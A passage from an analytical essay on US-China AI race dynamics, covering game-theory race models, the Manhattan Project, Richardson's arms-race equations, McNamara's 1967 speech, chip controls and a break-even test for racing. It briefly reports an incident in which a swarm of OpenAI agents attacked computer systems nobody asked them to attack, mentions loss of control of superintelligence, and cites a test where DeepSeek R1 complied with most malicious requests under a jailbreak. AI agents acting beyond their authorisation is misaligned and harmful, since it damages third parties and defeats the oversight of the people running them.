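GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano played one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the gap in progress best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

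The same model could respond to falling behind in opposite ways, depending on its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when last (33%) than when leading (20%). When its instructions described a company executive with a strong taste for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. Stronger models may do better, but until someone tests them the same way, their choices in this game are poor evidence of how an AI system or a government would behave in a real race.

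### Why the models disagree about openness

In all of these models, players can end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid, and a player's beliefs about its rival help determine how dangerous the race is. The models differ on whether better information would help. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities makes a highly decisive race more dangerous, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, revealing capabilities sooner never makes pacing harder to sustain.

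The results differ mainly because only some of the models let players respond to each other. States that choose their safety only once cannot reward a rival for restraint or punish it for cheating. They can use information only to judge how close the race is, and a close race is a reason to cut safety. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back, and can threaten to race if it doesn't. The result in *Racing to Ruin* falls between these because firms can respond, but only by stopping for good. Stopping first is therefore a gamble, so firms may prefer to wait for proof when trust is low.

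AI companies release new AI models every few months and watch each other closely, so the race models with repeated responses probably describe most of a race better than the one with a single choice. The single-choice model may fit the end of a race better, if a small lead could then decide the race before a rival had time to react. Publishing exact capabilities would be most dangerous then, but evidence that a rival has slowed down could still be useful, particularly if it did not also reveal how close the two sides were.

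The models also assume that states know how likely each level of capability is, and that firms know how likely a rival is to be crazy, even when they cannot see which kind of rival they face. A worst-case planner who uses the maxmin rule would ignore those probabilities and assume the most dangerous possibility. Nobody has yet tested how people in such a race behave when they can't see their rival's progress. Researchers could do so by hiding the opponent's steps in half of the races in the game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed.

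## The argument "if we don't build it, they will"

A government that is certain its rival will never stop has no reason to stop either. Politicians usually express this belief as an argument for building a dangerous technology, "if we don't build it, they will." President Trump used a version of it in September 2026, when he rejected calls to slow AI down and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

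The full argument needs four premises. The table lists them with the kind of evidence that would bear on each.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will build the technology whatever we do | A large state program that began before ours | A rival that mostly copies us, or has other goals |
| Its having the technology first is worse than our having it first | Signs that it would use a short lead to attack or coerce others | Signs that the second country could still deter the first |
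| Our effort changes who is first | A close race that chips or money could decide | A lead so long that we would win at a slower pace, or a rival that steals what we build |
| The race adds less danger than it removes | Tests showing that faster work is nearly as safe | Accidents caused by haste, or a rival that prepares to attack |

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for an AI race into similar claims and notes that people usually debate only whether to race and take the other claims for granted.

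*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical example in which the argument works. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Building therefore halves the chance of the worst outcome. But if new intelligence reports lowered the estimate for China to 5%, holding back would be safer. A planner who assumed the worst about China would put that estimate at 100% and build even if the chance of losing control were 99%.

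### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with this argument. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In a letter dated August 2, 1939, written with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. That year, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, decided that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a bomb.

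These fears were reasonable. Germany had uranium, a strong chemical industry and some of the world's best physicists, and its army started a uranium program in 1939. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the work small. The United States was greatly expanding its own project at the time and did not know that Germany had largely dropped out.

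British intelligence judged early in 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted firmer proof. In November 1944 Alsos, an American scientific intelligence mission, found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that the Germans had no bomb and were still struggling to build a working reactor.

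Rotblat had joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos earlier in 1944. When he heard late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of December. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay he recalled that most of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

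The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Shortly before his death he called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger of a German bomb had partly justified it.

Einstein's regret relies on information that nobody had in 1939. With a war about to start, even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb was a good reason to begin. That reason was gone by December 1944. American leaders might still have chosen to continue in order to end the war with Japan, but that was a different argument and needed a separate defense, because Japan was nowhere near having a bomb. The project seems never to have required anyone to ask whether the original reason still held. By late 1944 it employed more than 100,000 people, most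 of whom did not know what they were making.

The advantage of being first was also temporary. Katzke and Futerman note that key information leaked from the project to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later.

The Soviet biological weapons program better supports the expectation that a rival will continue regardless, since the Soviets expanded it after the United States had ended its own. But the United States did not restart its program when it learned of the Soviet one, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. So even a country that correctly predicts its rival will build a weapon may not need to build the same one.

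### The case for American leadership in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." artificial general intelligence. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Einstein's warning in 1939 had offered some evidence by mentioning the uranium mines.

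Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the most detailed recent version of this argument. The company wrote in May, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It fears that China's government would use the best models to automate repression and hacking. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the government could have searched American infrastructure for flaws before anyone could fix them.

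Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, China is only a few months behind, and companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without enough testing. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are already less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

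This is mainly an argument for slowing China down. If China had fewer chips, the American lead could grow without American labs working any faster, and Anthropic thinks a longer lead would make safety work easier. The company would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones by using smuggled or rented American chips and by copying American models. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because its laboratories would have fewer new models to copy. This undermines the claim that they would keep advancing regardless of what American laboratories do. They could still catch up with the last American model released, but they would then have to advance on their own.

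### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of Anthropic's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objected mainly to the idea that a short lead in 2028 would decide the competition. In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Ding joked that such AI is always two years away.

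AI has advanced much faster since he wrote that, so the joke is dated. Ding makes a stronger point about adoption. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads the same way, a country that gets a model six months late will lose little. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

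Hacking is probably an exception, because one team can use a new model against many targets at once. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs too. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the state early access to such a model, though the rules are vague about who must report.

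He is also unconvinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. He accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but Anthropic did not mention the drawback.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons.

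- **War.** If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack data centers before the project finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or thought it might win the race itself.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would probably also have improved very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
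- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies, which would threaten the democracy they had set out to defend.

This reasoning weakens Aschenbrenner's case more than Anthropic's, because he expects a decisive advantage, while Anthropic wrote that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Someone who expects a smaller advantage has less reason to fear a Chinese attack, but also less reason to race.

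Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of its rival holding back at q should hold back if

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or q > 1/9

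It therefore does better by holding back if there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. These payoffs are invented. With a larger reward for racing alone, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman rule this out because they think winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

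*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before a selfish state would rather pause. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state's win has a 15% chance of leading to a disaster that harms both. C is the harm from a disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When only winning matters and the outcome is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas give the following minimum values of C.

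| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader, with a small lead | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| The laggard, slightly behind | 2.8 | 13.4 |

(The small lead is two-thirds of the boost that a state gets from racing.)

If the two states are equal and a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both race. If it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about who would win makes pausing more attractive. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states to 0.8 and 2.2.

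A leader that wrongly assumes its rival has caught up will be too reluctant to pause, since its threshold for a joint pause rises from 0.4 to 1.6. But in this model the laggard is usually harder to persuade. A joint pause between unequal states requires a C of at least 2.8, rising toward 4.2 as the lead grows. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that a large American lead would give talks with China the best chance. The model leaves out bargaining, so it can't show whether the United States could use its lead to pressure China into an agreement or offer it something in return.

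Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite open letters from researchers, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. This is weak evidence about the American and Chinese governments, which matter most. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and American polls don't show what Chinese leaders believe. Two members of Roussel's team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

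### Is China's leadership racing for general AI?

Some Chinese companies want to build very powerful AI. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute cited this plan to argue that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

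The Chinese government's published plans, by contrast, emphasize using AI throughout the economy. Mateusz found in early 2025 that Chinese leaders had taken no clear position on whether to seek AI that could dominate the world, and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. Anthropic notes that the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese army has bought AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. These facts show that China wants a strong AI industry and military, but a government could want both without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

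Outsiders have also seen no sign that China is pooling its chips for such a race, and a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would be about a year behind on compute.

It seems most likely that Chinese companies would eventually build general AI even if American ones stopped, but that the Chinese government has not yet made it a national race. This supports the claim that China will build it at some point, but doesn't show that it would do so soon after an American slowdown, as the argument for racing requires.

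### The 2026 debate on slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the pace of AI development. Besides the faster progress, he was worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
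2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax", and Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that European governments also ruled out halting AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that were afraid of their own unreleased models to slow down on their own and stop asking for permission. His advice doesn't fit well with Trump's objection that a slowdown helps China, since a voluntary slowdown gives China the same opening as a government-imposed one.

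Chinese critics focused on another part of the essay, where Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. But neither reaction shows that China would refuse a deal. Later that month, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

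In that essay, published on November 30, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

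The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that its model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so they could use what they learned when training began. Two or three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so the objection that China would continue is weak against this delay, especially since better security could prevent a theft that would erase the lead. But such a short delay also adds very little time for safety work.

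The objection has more force against longer delays. Amodei also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. With a 12-month lead, the United States would still be ahead after that delay. With a lead of two or three months, like the gap between released models, it might fall behind, unless Chinese laboratories also slowed down because they had less to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that tighter chip controls can protect it.

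## How preparing for the worst can bring it about

A rival may build an AI program partly because of what it sees the other side do. In that case, preparing for a feared program can create it. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" leave out this possibility by treating the rival's plans as fixed.

Suppose American officials fear that China has a secret project to build superintelligence, when it has none. They move thousands of chips into a military laboratory and tighten export controls. Chinese officials can see the laboratory and the controls, but not the secret American estimate that prompted them. Because they know China has no such project, self-defense seems to them an unlikely motive. They conclude that the United States wants to dominate China, and they start a project of their own. When American analysts find it, they take it as proof that they were right. They would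 see their mistake if they knew when the project began, but they may know only when they found it.

### Richardson's arithmetic

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, wrote equations for this kind of spiral between the world wars. In them, a country's arms spending rises faster when its rival spends more, and slower when its own spending is already a heavy burden. Spending settles where the two pressures balance. A simple version of that balance is

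own effort = 4 + 0.6 × (1 + δ) × rival's effort

The 4 is what a country would spend even if its rival spent nothing, and 0.6 is the strength of its response to what it thinks the rival is spending. The overestimate is δ, so a δ of 0.5 means that the country thinks its rival spends half as much again as it really does. If both countries follow this rule with the same δ, they settle at

steady effort = 4 / (1 − 0.6 × (1 + δ))

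| Overestimate (δ) | Response to each unit of real effort | Steady effort of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 40 |
| Two-thirds or more | 1.00 or more | None, because effort keeps rising |

The first 25 points of error add 6 to each side's effort, and the next 25 add 24. Once δ reaches two-thirds, each side more than matches every increase by the other, so their effort never settles at a stable level.

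The model also shows how a false estimate can become true. Suppose both countries spend 10 and then start to overestimate each other's spending by half, so that each thinks the other spends 15. Each raises its spending to 13. Each now thinks the other spends 19.5, and raises its spending to 15.7. After two rounds, both are spending more than the 15 that each wrongly attributed to the other at the start.

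If one country overestimates its rival by half and the other estimates accurately, their spending settles at about 16.5 and 13.9 respectively, compared with 40 each when both overestimate. One government's overestimate therefore raises spending on both sides, but when both overestimate, either can prevent most of the increase by correcting its own estimates.

These results depend heavily on the response of 0.6. With a response of 0.2, a 50% overestimate would raise steady effort only from 5 to 5.7. The results also depend on the error growing in proportion to the rival's effort. If the response were still 0.6 but each side overestimated by a fixed 5 units, both would settle at 17.5, and no fixed error could cause an endless race.

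The model has no budget limit either. Wohlstetter mocked a 1958 study that imagined the Soviets building 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million. That many missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year, and a government would give up long before spending that much. In the model, a stronger rival also always makes a country try harder, whereas in a Tullock contest a player who fears a much stronger rival cuts its effort.

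### When the rival was expanding anyway

A spiral looks much like a race against a country that had always planned to expand. The table shows three invented rivals that all spend 16 when the home country spends 16.

| Rival | Effort if the home country cuts to 10 | Effort if the home country stays at 16 | Effort if the home country rises to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened: spends 4 plus 0.75 of the home country's effort | 11.5 | 16 | 20.5 |
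| Committed: spends 16 whatever happens | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Opportunist: spends more when it sees a chance to get ahead | 19 | 16 | 13 |

Restraint works well against the frightened rival but backfires against the opportunist, which exploits it. A government that has always spent 16 cannot tell from spending alone which one it faces. To find out, it has to change its own effort or find other evidence of the rival's motives.

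### How a few committed racers can frighten everyone

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither overestimates the other. Baliga and Sjöström showed this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), which uses a simpler model than their later paper about inspectors. In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's.

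Suppose a state loses 10 if only its rival builds and gains 0.5 if only it builds, and that every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely. A state with a cost below 0.5 is a committed racer, which builds whatever it expects the other to do. Only 5% of states are like this. The rest would prefer that neither side built, but would rather build than be left behind. If p is the chance that the rival builds, a state should build when

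10p + 0.5 × (1 − p) > its own cost

Committed racers always build, so p is at least 5%, which makes building worthwhile for any state with a cost below 0.975, or 9.75% of states. The rival can work this out too, so p must be at least 9.75%, which makes building worthwhile for every state with a cost below 1.43. Officials continue this reasoning, before anyone has built anything, until every state chooses to build, even though 95% of states wanted no race.

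The fear spreads this far only because there are always some states just slightly harder to frighten than the last. If every state except the committed racers had a cost of at least 2, the chain would stop at 5%. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if committed racers are rare enough, talking first can make an arms race very unlikely, even though either side can lie.

### How states may still learn each other's motives

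A rational state should allow for the chance that its rival is arming out of fear. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is an aggressor at 20%, and expect an aggressor to build for certain. If they think a peaceful rival would build only 25% of the time, seeing it build raises the chance of an aggressor to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

If they realize that their own preparations have frightened the rival, they might expect even a peaceful rival to build 90% of the time. Seeing the rival build then raises the chance that it is hostile to only 22%.

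In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Andrew Kydd argued that even rational states can fall into a spiral, because neither is sure of the other's motives or of what the other thinks of its own. A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will use something like the 25% figure and become alarmed.

Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains when a sacrifice can build trust. Suppose that winning a rival's trust is worth 8 to a state. A defensive state that scraps some missiles loses 3 in safety, but an aggressor loses 12 because it needs the missiles for its attack. Only the defensive state will scrap them, so the rival learns that a state that does so is defensive. The rival would learn nothing from a sacrifice in which an aggressor lost less than 8, since the aggressor could make it too.

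By this standard, Beijing can learn little about American aims from Anthropic's six-week training delay. If the delay really postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, even a company determined to win could have accepted it. Letting foreign inspectors watch a laboratory's largest training runs would be more convincing, because a secret racer would have much more to lose by agreeing to it.

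### McNamara's speech of September 1967

The best-known official account of an arms spiral is *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech that US defense secretary Robert McNamara gave in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. McNamara began by defending caution: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He meant this to cover a rival's intentions as well as its capabilities. The word "plausible" put some limit on what to assume. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* required American forces to be sufficient in the worst conditions that planners could "reasonably" imagine.

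By then the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara calculated that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

Later in the speech he explained why the force was so large. In 1961 the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many more. He had no evidence that they would, but he ordered a large American build-up in case they did. When the Soviets built fewer than they could have, the United States was left with a bigger lead than he had planned or needed. He thought the Soviet build-up of the mid-1960s was partly a response. He did not aim to be able to destroy the Soviet missiles in a surprise attack, but Soviet planners could have feared that the United States would gain that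 ability, since they were no better able to read his intentions than he was to read theirs.

McNamara believed that the Soviets were not trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States, but he did not conclude that worst-case planning was a mistake. He called the question of Soviet intentions "in a sense" irrelevant, because America would keep its forces strong either way. Planning based on a rival's capabilities can keep a spiral going because planners who consider the rival's motives irrelevant have little reason to find out whether it is only afraid of them.

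The spiral was also McNamara's main argument against a heavy missile defense, according to the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech he announced a lighter defense directed at China. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, apparently did not accept the argument. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how, at a summit in June 1967, President Johnson failed to persuade him that missile defenses would set off an offensive arms race.

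Missiles with several warheads are a better example of worst-case planning provoking a response. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described a new Soviet defensive system near Leningrad that might be meant for missiles or aircraft. The United States developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, in case this system was one. It turned out to be for aircraft, but the United States began deploying the new missiles in 1970 anyway, and the Soviets deployed their own version a few years later. Multiple warheads were also a cheap way to hit more targets, so fear was not the only cause.

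### Did Soviet building follow American building?

McNamara's critics deny that the Soviets were mainly reacting to the United States. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) collects much of the critics' evidence. It quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". American defense spending fell by 38% after inflation between 1968 and 1978, while the Soviets greatly expanded their nuclear forces. Richard Perle, a Reagan administration official, told the researchers that freezing the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles had encouraged the Soviets by giving them a fixed number of targets to plan against.

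This evidence refutes McNamara's claim that a build-up on one side will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". It is weaker against Richardson's version, in which how fast a country builds depends on the size of its rival's forces. The Soviets had 570 intercontinental missiles in mid-1967, well behind the American total. Richardson would have expected a frightened country in that position to keep building even while American numbers stayed the same. His theory is less able to explain the years after about 1970, when the Soviets had overtaken the Americans in these missiles and continued to build.

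Soviet industry is part of the explanation. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon that found that the Soviets responded to advances in the quality of American weapons, but that the quantity they built depended mainly on the needs of their own defense industry. That fits the history of multiple warheads. The researchers also relied on interviews with former American officials, many of whom had run or defended the programs in question and had reason to deny that they had provoked the Soviets. The Pentagon's official history found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected both a simple action-reaction cycle and the idea of an unstoppable Soviet plan.

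A build-up can also lead a rival to cut its forces. In the 1980s the United States put new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate both kinds. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the American missiles may not have been the only reason for the agreement.

Wohlstetter made a different argument against the spiral in *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), pointing out that underestimating a rival can be expensive too. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on air defenses because planners assumed it would not face intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast would have made defenses against bombers look much less useful. Wohlstetter also argued that the United States could hardly be racing, because its spending on nuclear forces had been falling since about 1961.

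In the mid-1960s, even McNamara's cautious forecast of Soviet launchers was too low. In his memorandum to Johnson, he predicted 600 to 700 for the 1968 fiscal year, above the official intelligence estimate of 514 to 582. The Soviets had 720 by October 1967, early in that fiscal year. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter without disputing his figures. According to the Arms Control Association, Warnke thought the competition was senseless and the two countries were "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere".

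### What would show a spiral in AI

The United States and China would both spend more on AI as it became more useful, so rising spending in both countries does not show that they are in a spiral. Better evidence would be a Chinese decision that followed an American one, responded to it specifically, and made little commercial sense otherwise. Records in which officials gave their reasons would be better still, but historians waited decades for the Soviet equivalents, and many are still secret. Analysts can also watch what happens when one side relaxes, because a rival that was only reacting should then relax too, although perhaps slowly.

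American chip controls are the best case to examine. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022, and China has since built up its own chip industry. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, describes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) how Huawei has tried to rebuild the entire supply chain inside China.

But China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of about 204 billion in 2019, and a third of about 344 billion in 2024. If the increase from the second fund to the third had been the same percentage as from the first to the second, the third would have been about 300 billion. It was about 15% larger than that, which could be a reaction to the controls, but three funds are too few to establish a trend. The second fund may also have been partly a reaction, since it came a few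 months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei.

The controls probably had a clearer effect on customers. Chinese companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips until the controls restricted their access to Nvidia's best ones. In the summer of 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H20s to China again, and Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying them. So China kept pushing for domestic chips even after Washington eased the pressure. It may have wanted independence all along, as a committed rival would, or it may have acted out of fear that Washington would cut it off again.

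A country's effort can also rise while its capability falls, which was not true of the missile race. Suppose the controls made China spend 50% more on computing but halved what each yuan bought. China would then have 75% of the computing power it would have had without them. Supporters of the controls could call this a success, but opponents could reply that China would be more hostile and that its new factories might become efficient later.

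China has clearly retaliated in other ways. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. But an export ban is not racing, because it does not make China develop AI faster or less carefully.

### How Beijing reads American talk of a race

Triolo calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. He worries that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes those companies' chips. The prophecy may not have come true by 2025. Triolo thought then that Chinese officials knew of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not worked out all its implications.

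Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion more than a year later in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no clear signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they fear that China might feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how this could happen, since a president who says "Whoever wins AI, wins" makes the United States sound like a committed racer. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the American government has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. That is weak evidence of restraint, since some officials loosened them because they believed that selling chips to China would help America win.

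Beijing's talks about restricting access to Chinese models and its draft sanctions are some evidence of a spiral, but each could have another cause. Companies may want to protect valuable models from copying, and Beijing drafted the sanctions in response to a trade threat. Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence could be read as a response to American ambitions, but the company also expects to sell more cloud computing.

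So far, the two governments seem to be reacting to each other mainly with restrictions and threats of sanctions. There is much less evidence that either is building AI faster because of the other's preparations. Nobody has measured how strongly they respond, which is the 0.6 in Richardson's equation, so no one can say how large an overestimate would start a runaway race.

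## When assuming the worst is justified

A government that fears a rival's hidden project has to decide whether to speed up before it knows how the rival will react. It can compare the loss it expects racing to avert with the harm it expects racing to do. Racing pays when

p × r × L > c + q × D + s × L

On the left, p is the chance that the rival has a hidden lead, L is the loss that lead would cause, and r is the share of that loss that racing would avert. On the right, c is the cost of racing, q is the extra chance of a disaster that does harm D, and s is the extra chance of suffering the loss L because of the rival's response.

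Suppose L is 100 and racing would avert 40% of it. Racing costs 0.5, adds a 2% chance of a disaster with a harm of 150, and provokes no response, so the right side is 0.5 + 0.02 × 150 = 3.5. At a 5% chance of a hidden lead, racing averts an expected loss of 2 and fails the test, but at 25% it averts 10 and passes. The break-even chance is a little under 9%.

| Assumptions | Lowest p at which racing pays |
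|---|---|
| As above | 9% |
| The rival's response adds a 5% chance of the loss | 21% |
| Racing averts only 10% of the loss | 35% |
| A disaster is ten times as bad as the loss | 51% |
| All three changes together | Racing never pays |

A planner who thinks only about the worst case for the rival sets p to 1 and often leaves out q and s. Doing both makes the comparison 40 against 0.5. Leaving out q and s would be a serious mistake even with a sensible estimate of p, because racing would seem worthwhile whenever p exceeded 1.25%. Even if a hidden lead were certain, racing would fail the test if it added more than about a 26% chance of disaster.

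These numbers are invented, and a real government would have a range for each. It can still run the test at both ends of each range to see which disagreements affect the decision. It also has to repeat the test when the evidence changes. By this test, the fear of a German bomb would probably have justified the Manhattan Project in 1939 but not in December 1944.

### Preparing and racing

A government that fears a rival is ahead can respond in ways other than training more powerful models faster. Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma suggests asking whether a response makes that government safer without making others less safe. The table applies that question to five responses.

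| Response | Use if the rival has no hidden lead | How it could alarm the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws and protecting power grids | Stops criminals and other attackers | Very little |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Stops other thieves | It hides progress |
| Monitoring the rival | Corrects the estimate of p | Spies could also steal methods |
| Keeping spare chips and power | Can serve ordinary customers | It looks like preparation for a race |
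| Training frontier models faster | Brings commercial gains, but also accidents | It threatens to leave the rival behind |

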